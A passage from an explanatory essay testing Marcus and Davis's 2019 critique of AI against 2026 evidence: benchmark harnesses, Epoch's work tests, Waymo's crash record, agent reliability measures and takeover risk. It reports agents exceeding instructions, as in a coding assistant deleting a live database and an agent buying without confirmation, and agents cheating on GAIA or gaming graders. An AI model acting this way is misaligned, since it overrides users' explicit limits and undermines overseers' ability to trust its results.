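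The two columns differ in the harness, the software around the model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a harness determines which tools a model can use and what it remembers between requests. ARC Prize's standard harness lets every model keep any notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between steps and condenses a long history so the model can keep using it.

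In July, OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* had argued that the company's models train and work with their earlier reasoning available, so a test that discards it handicaps them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize answered that a common setup keeps comparisons fair. Both are right, because the two setups serve different purposes. The right-hand column shows what the finished product can do, while the left-hand column is better for comparing models under equal conditions and reverses the order of the two November models.

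GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, which is real progress on unfamiliar problems. But each game is a small closed world where every action has a definite effect and a level is either finished or not. A score of 100 percent is therefore compatible with Marcus and Davis's view that closed systems are easier for machines than open ones.

### Real work

The research group Epoch AI ran a more open-ended test using tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it graded six recent models by hand against the standard it expects of its employees, and none met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although the two are roughly level on the index Epoch compiles from benchmarks. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their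 first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

The 17-point difference between the two models is the best recent evidence for the illusory progress gap, because their benchmark index scores gave no reason to expect a difference. But the study was small, and one organisation graded the kind of work it does itself. It also doesn't show that the progress behind the index is illusory. To show that, Epoch would have had to find that much older models did about as well on the same tasks, which seems very unlikely.

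### Open problems

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. The work on open problems is much stronger evidence than the benchmark score, because an open problem has no answer key that could have leaked into the training data, and a proof isn't a stand-in for some other achievement.

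In November 2026, work with AI led to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It concerns the function that begins

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

and extends to complex numbers for which the sum itself makes no sense. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part ½, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. Mathematicians had tried to prove this for more than a century and a half.

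That is progress on a hard problem. Marcus and Davis could reply that by "hard" they meant open-ended, like following a conversation or running a household, and that mathematics has exact rules. This is consistent with what they wrote in 2019. But a problem can then be as hard as any that people have ever solved and still count as easy by their definition, so the word "easy" has become misleading. The proof doesn't show whether the same system would give good advice about lemonade.

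### Did hybrid AI win?

Many of today's systems combine a language model with other tools. They run programs, search the web and, in mathematics, can use a proof checker, a program that tests every step of a proof written in a formal language against fixed rules of logic. The model proposes a proof, and the checker either accepts it or reports where it fails so that the model can try again. Developers can also train the model by rewarding it for proofs that pass.

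This appears to be the hybrid design that Marcus and Davis asked for. Marcus said in 2022 that he would consider it a paradigm shift if the field began using language models as one component of a larger system, such as one with a memory for symbolic statements. He put the chance that AI would need symbol manipulation at 80 percent, against the 34 percent implied by Alexander's forecasts. In an interview with Hoffmann, in *Not on the Best Path*, he claimed that AlphaFold, DeepMind's Nobel-winning program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is also a hybrid.

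Researchers on the other side say the network does the thinking. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that a network trained to predict text well is "learning a world model", as quoted in The Yale Review. (He has since said that such models generalise "dramatically worse than people".) On this view, a proof checker is a tool, and using one doesn't make a mathematician a hybrid. Sutton's argument also supports this view, since the checker contains no human insight into how to find a proof.

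The checker depends on the neural network for proofs to check. The network would still produce proofs without the checker, but people would have to find the mistakes. So the discoveries are mainly a success for neural networks, while much of the reliability comes from the symbolic part. Marcus and Davis cared most about reliability, so they deserve some credit here.

The games are harder for Marcus and Davis to count as support for their view. Hoffmann reports Marcus saying that even combining neural networks with classical AI would not be enough for a system that can observe something and build structured representations of how it works. ARC Prize observed GPT-6 Astra doing very nearly that when it explored an unfamiliar game and wrote down the mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand it had invented. Marcus was right that explicit symbols are useful for such problems, but here a trained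 network produced them itself, which counts against the stronger claim that people have to build them in.

A proof checker does not supply the common sense that Marcus and Davis wanted from a hybrid. It applies the rules of logic to whatever definitions someone has given it. It can reject a false step in a proof about prime numbers, but no comparable program exists for most everyday advice, so users still depend on the language model to get that advice right.

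## Driverless cars, software agents and the argument about existential risk

Driving was one of Marcus and Davis's main examples of the robustness gap. Keeping a car in its lane on a clear day is comparatively easy, because the training data contain many clear days. Outliers, situations too unusual to appear often in any data, are harder. Each kind is rare, but there are so many kinds that a large fleet will meet some of them every day. *Rebooting AI* cites Teslas that repeatedly ran into the backs of parked emergency vehicles while using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. People seldom see a fire engine stopped in a motorway lane either, but they know to avoid a large solid object in the road.

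### Waymo's record

Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By September 2026 it was operating in 13 metropolitan areas, according to Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* It provides more than half a million rides a week, as Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports. By the end of June its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and Waymo gives these crash rates for them:

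| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The figures for human drivers come from police records for the same cities. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the injury figure to allow for the third or so of injury crashes that nobody reports.

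The company has an interest in these numbers, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) did its own count and reached a similar conclusion. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that researchers removed duplicate reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. Waymo's rate was only 35 percent lower than that of human drivers in San Francisco, and it was 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

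*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. This must lower the injury figures somewhat, since those cars have no passenger to injure. But airbag crashes fell by just as much as the injury figures, and crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93 percent, so empty seats can't explain most of the difference. Raw crash counts can also make the cars look worse. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, but the rate per mile fell, according to *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026).

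Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, gave Sataua a better reason for caution. He said Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of those miles were driven by a system that no longer exists.

### Construction sites and floods

In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. Another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which officers slow all the traffic behind them. There were no collisions or injuries. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures, but the cars kept entering construction zones. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every city.

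Later that month heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* describes one car blocking a flooded junction and another disabled elsewhere. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, but still had to suspend the service.

These are the sort of outliers Marcus and Davis had in mind, and Waymo's crash figures leave most of them out. The comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets and excludes cases where a car drives into a closed lane without hitting anything. An average over hundreds of millions of miles also mostly measures ordinary driving, where a computer has advantages that require no common sense, such as never being drunk, drowsy or distracted by a phone. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, while human drivers would have had about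 404.

So a driverless car can be much safer than a human driver on average and still handle roadworks much worse. Marcus and Davis were right that rare situations are the difficulty, but a safe taxi service did not have to wait until machines handled them as people do.

### Maps, sensors and people on call

Waymo has managed this partly by reducing the number of surprises. Its cars drive only within fixed areas and, as analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out, only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. In Nashville, for instance, Waymo offers its rides for teenagers across 50 square miles. The map gives the car the position of lanes and junctions, so the car mainly has to deal with whatever moves or has changed. Construction sites are hard because the map is out of date there. A map is also explicit knowledge that people have supplied, so Marcus and Davis can fairly count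 it in favour of their hybrid approach.

Besides cameras, the cars carry radar and lidar, which measures distances by timing pulses of laser light. An image classifier may fail to recognise an overturned school bus, but lidar will still detect something large and solid in the lane, so the car can brake without identifying the object.

Finally, remote staff can step in when a car gets into difficulty. Reimer said that so many people work behind the scenes that "it is not autonomous driving." Remote help probably does more to get stuck cars moving than to prevent crashes, which usually happen too fast for anyone to be called. It also depends on a person or the car's software noticing the problem early enough.

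Waymo's figures don't show how much each of these contributed to the 82 percent reduction, because they compare the whole service with human drivers. Separating the contributions would require trials of the same cars without maps, without lidar or without remote staff. The record is therefore strong evidence that the whole arrangement is safe on the streets where it operates, but much weaker evidence of how the driving software would perform elsewhere.

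### Measuring the reliability of agents

A software agent rarely has the equivalent of a mapped service area. It might have to search any website or change any file that its user can. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) opens with some of the consequences. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database after being told not to, and OpenAI's Operator bought something without asking for the required confirmation.

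Developers usually report how often an agent succeeds. The researchers, who work at Princeton, argue that this leaves out most of what engineers in aviation or nuclear power mean by reliability. They propose twelve measures in four groups:

- *Consistency* is whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task.
- *Robustness* is how much of its accuracy survives when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user rewords the request.
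- *Predictability* is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- *Safety* is how often it breaks rules such as checking a customer's identity, and how serious the consequences are.

For the most important consistency measure, the agent attempts each task five times. If it succeeds in a fraction *p* of the attempts, its score for the task is (2*p* − 1)². Five successes give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. An airline's agent that grants a refund on three attempts and refuses it on two, with the same customer and the same policy, therefore gets close to the worst possible score.

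The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. The other, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, and the team used only the 26 tasks that had no known errors. They also had to stop the agents from cheating. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that agents often went straight to websites where someone had posted GAIA's answers.

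Accuracy rose much faster than consistency. In the tracker, the least accurate agent succeeded 16.7 percent of the time and scored 0.72 for consistency overall, while the most accurate succeeded 80 percent of the time and scored 0.77.

This comparison exaggerates the problem, though, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. A very weak agent therefore starts with a high score and has little room to improve. It is fairer to look at two fairly capable models and ask how much of the remaining shortfall the newer one removed. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* give the scores:

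| Customer-service tasks | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% | 48% |
| Consistency | 0.80 | 0.84 | 18% |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 | 42% |

Measured this way, overall reliability nearly kept pace with accuracy, mostly because GPT-5.5 estimated its own chances of success much better. Consistency still lagged well behind. Results were worse on GAIA, where Princeton found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than the models they replaced. GAIA's tasks are more open-ended, so these results fit Marcus and Davis's view that open conditions are harder.

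Most agents coped well when the researchers made tools time out or return errors, but some unexpectedly did noticeably worse when a request was reworded. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general. The study also ended before OpenAI released the GPT-6 models.

### One error in a hundred steps

Small error rates matter because agents work in long sequences. Suppose a task has 100 steps, the agent gets each one right 99 percent of the time, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of completing the task is

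0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

An agent that almost always gets each step right would therefore fail at nearly two tasks in three. An agent that got 95 percent of steps right would finish fewer than one task in a hundred. To finish nine tasks in ten, an agent could make only about one error in 950 steps.

But the calculation assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. If the agent checks each step, catches nine errors out of ten and redoes those steps, the uncorrected error rate drops from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent. The agent's chance of finishing rises from 37 percent to about 90 percent, although it is no better at doing each step the first time. This is realistic for some work, because checking a result is often easier than producing it. For example, an agent that can't write faultless code can still run it and see that it crashes, as a programmer can.

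The checks have to catch the mistakes, however, and an agent that misread the instructions may misread them again when it reviews its work. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task, then calculated how often a success had received a higher rating than a failure. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ratings would score 1. The most accurate agent in the tracker scored 0.54, so its ratings were almost useless for finding the failures. A user would do far better to rely on a test that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, such as running the program or comparing the refund with the original payment.

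### Doorknobs and takeovers

Marcus and Davis used the weakness of existing machines to argue against the fear that a superintelligent AI would take over the world. They wrote in *Rebooting AI* that robots struggled to turn doorknobs, and compared such fears to people in the fourteenth century worrying about traffic accidents, when "good hygiene might have been a whole lot more helpful". To take over the world, a machine would have to outmanoeuvre people trying to stop it in every sort of unfamiliar situation, and machines that struggled with doorknobs were nowhere near that. Marcus and Davis thought the nearer danger was that people would give power to unreliable AI.

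This was a sensible description of AI in 2019, but it is a weak reason not to worry about later systems, because the argument depends on how quickly AI improves. People in the fourteenth century had some five hundred years to prepare for the motor car. GPT-2 lost track of someone's dry cleaning, and within about seven years its successor GPT-6 Astra was helping to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. If making powerful AI safe takes decades of research, that research has to begin while the machines are still clumsy. Doorknobs were also an odd choice of test, since a system that can write software and send messages could do a great deal of harm without hands.

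Marcus and Davis could answer that their argument was about priorities, and that the unreliable systems were the ones already hurting people. That is fair, but it treats unreliability as a kind of protection against the larger danger, and often it isn't. Take a program that tries to break into computer networks and fails 99 times out of 100. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance that it gets in at least once is

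1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63.

Just as small chances of error add up over a long task, small chances of success add up for an attacker who can keep trying. The attempts are not independent, because a failed one may alert the defenders, but an attacker can move on to other targets. Success rates are also no longer so low. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help, though no defenders were working against them.

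A takeover would be harder than a break-in because it would need a long series of successes against people who were fighting back. Reliability therefore matters more for a takeover, and the doorknob argument still partly applies.

### Marcus and Christiano in 2026

Marcus still thinks AI is unlikely to cause human extinction, but he has become far more alarmed about harms short of it. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) responds to a post by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Marcus answers that people are too widely spread, varied and resilient for machines to wipe them out. "My p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high", he writes, where "p" stands for probability. He fears pathogens designed with AI, wars started by AI-generated disinformation, and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure.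 Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reports that a month later Marcus was warning that AI would cause deaths and that the industry could not be left to regulate itself.

He argues, as in 2019, that the machines are too unreliable rather than too smart, and that people are rapidly giving them too much power. He wants a pause in building them, or at least in deploying them, until they are reliable and trustworthy. He thinks engineers may have to return to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input.

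In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia, Christiano is concerned that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Marcus argues that humanity would survive an attempted takeover, but people could survive and still lose control of their governments and economies, which he would presumably call a dystopia.

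They disagree more about the cause. Marcus worries about systems that fail at what people ask of them, whereas Christiano worries about systems that become very good at something people did not want. Determinism would not help with Christiano's problem. The simple network that learned to copy only even numbers was deterministic, and it got every odd number wrong. Rabanser and colleagues give a similar warning about their own measures: an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user never intended. Marcus does say that AI should be aligned with human values before the pause ends, so his condition for ending it covers Christiano's concern even though his technical remedy doesn't. An agent that reliably games its tests would pass many reliability checks, so regulators deciding when to end the pause would need some other way to detect it.
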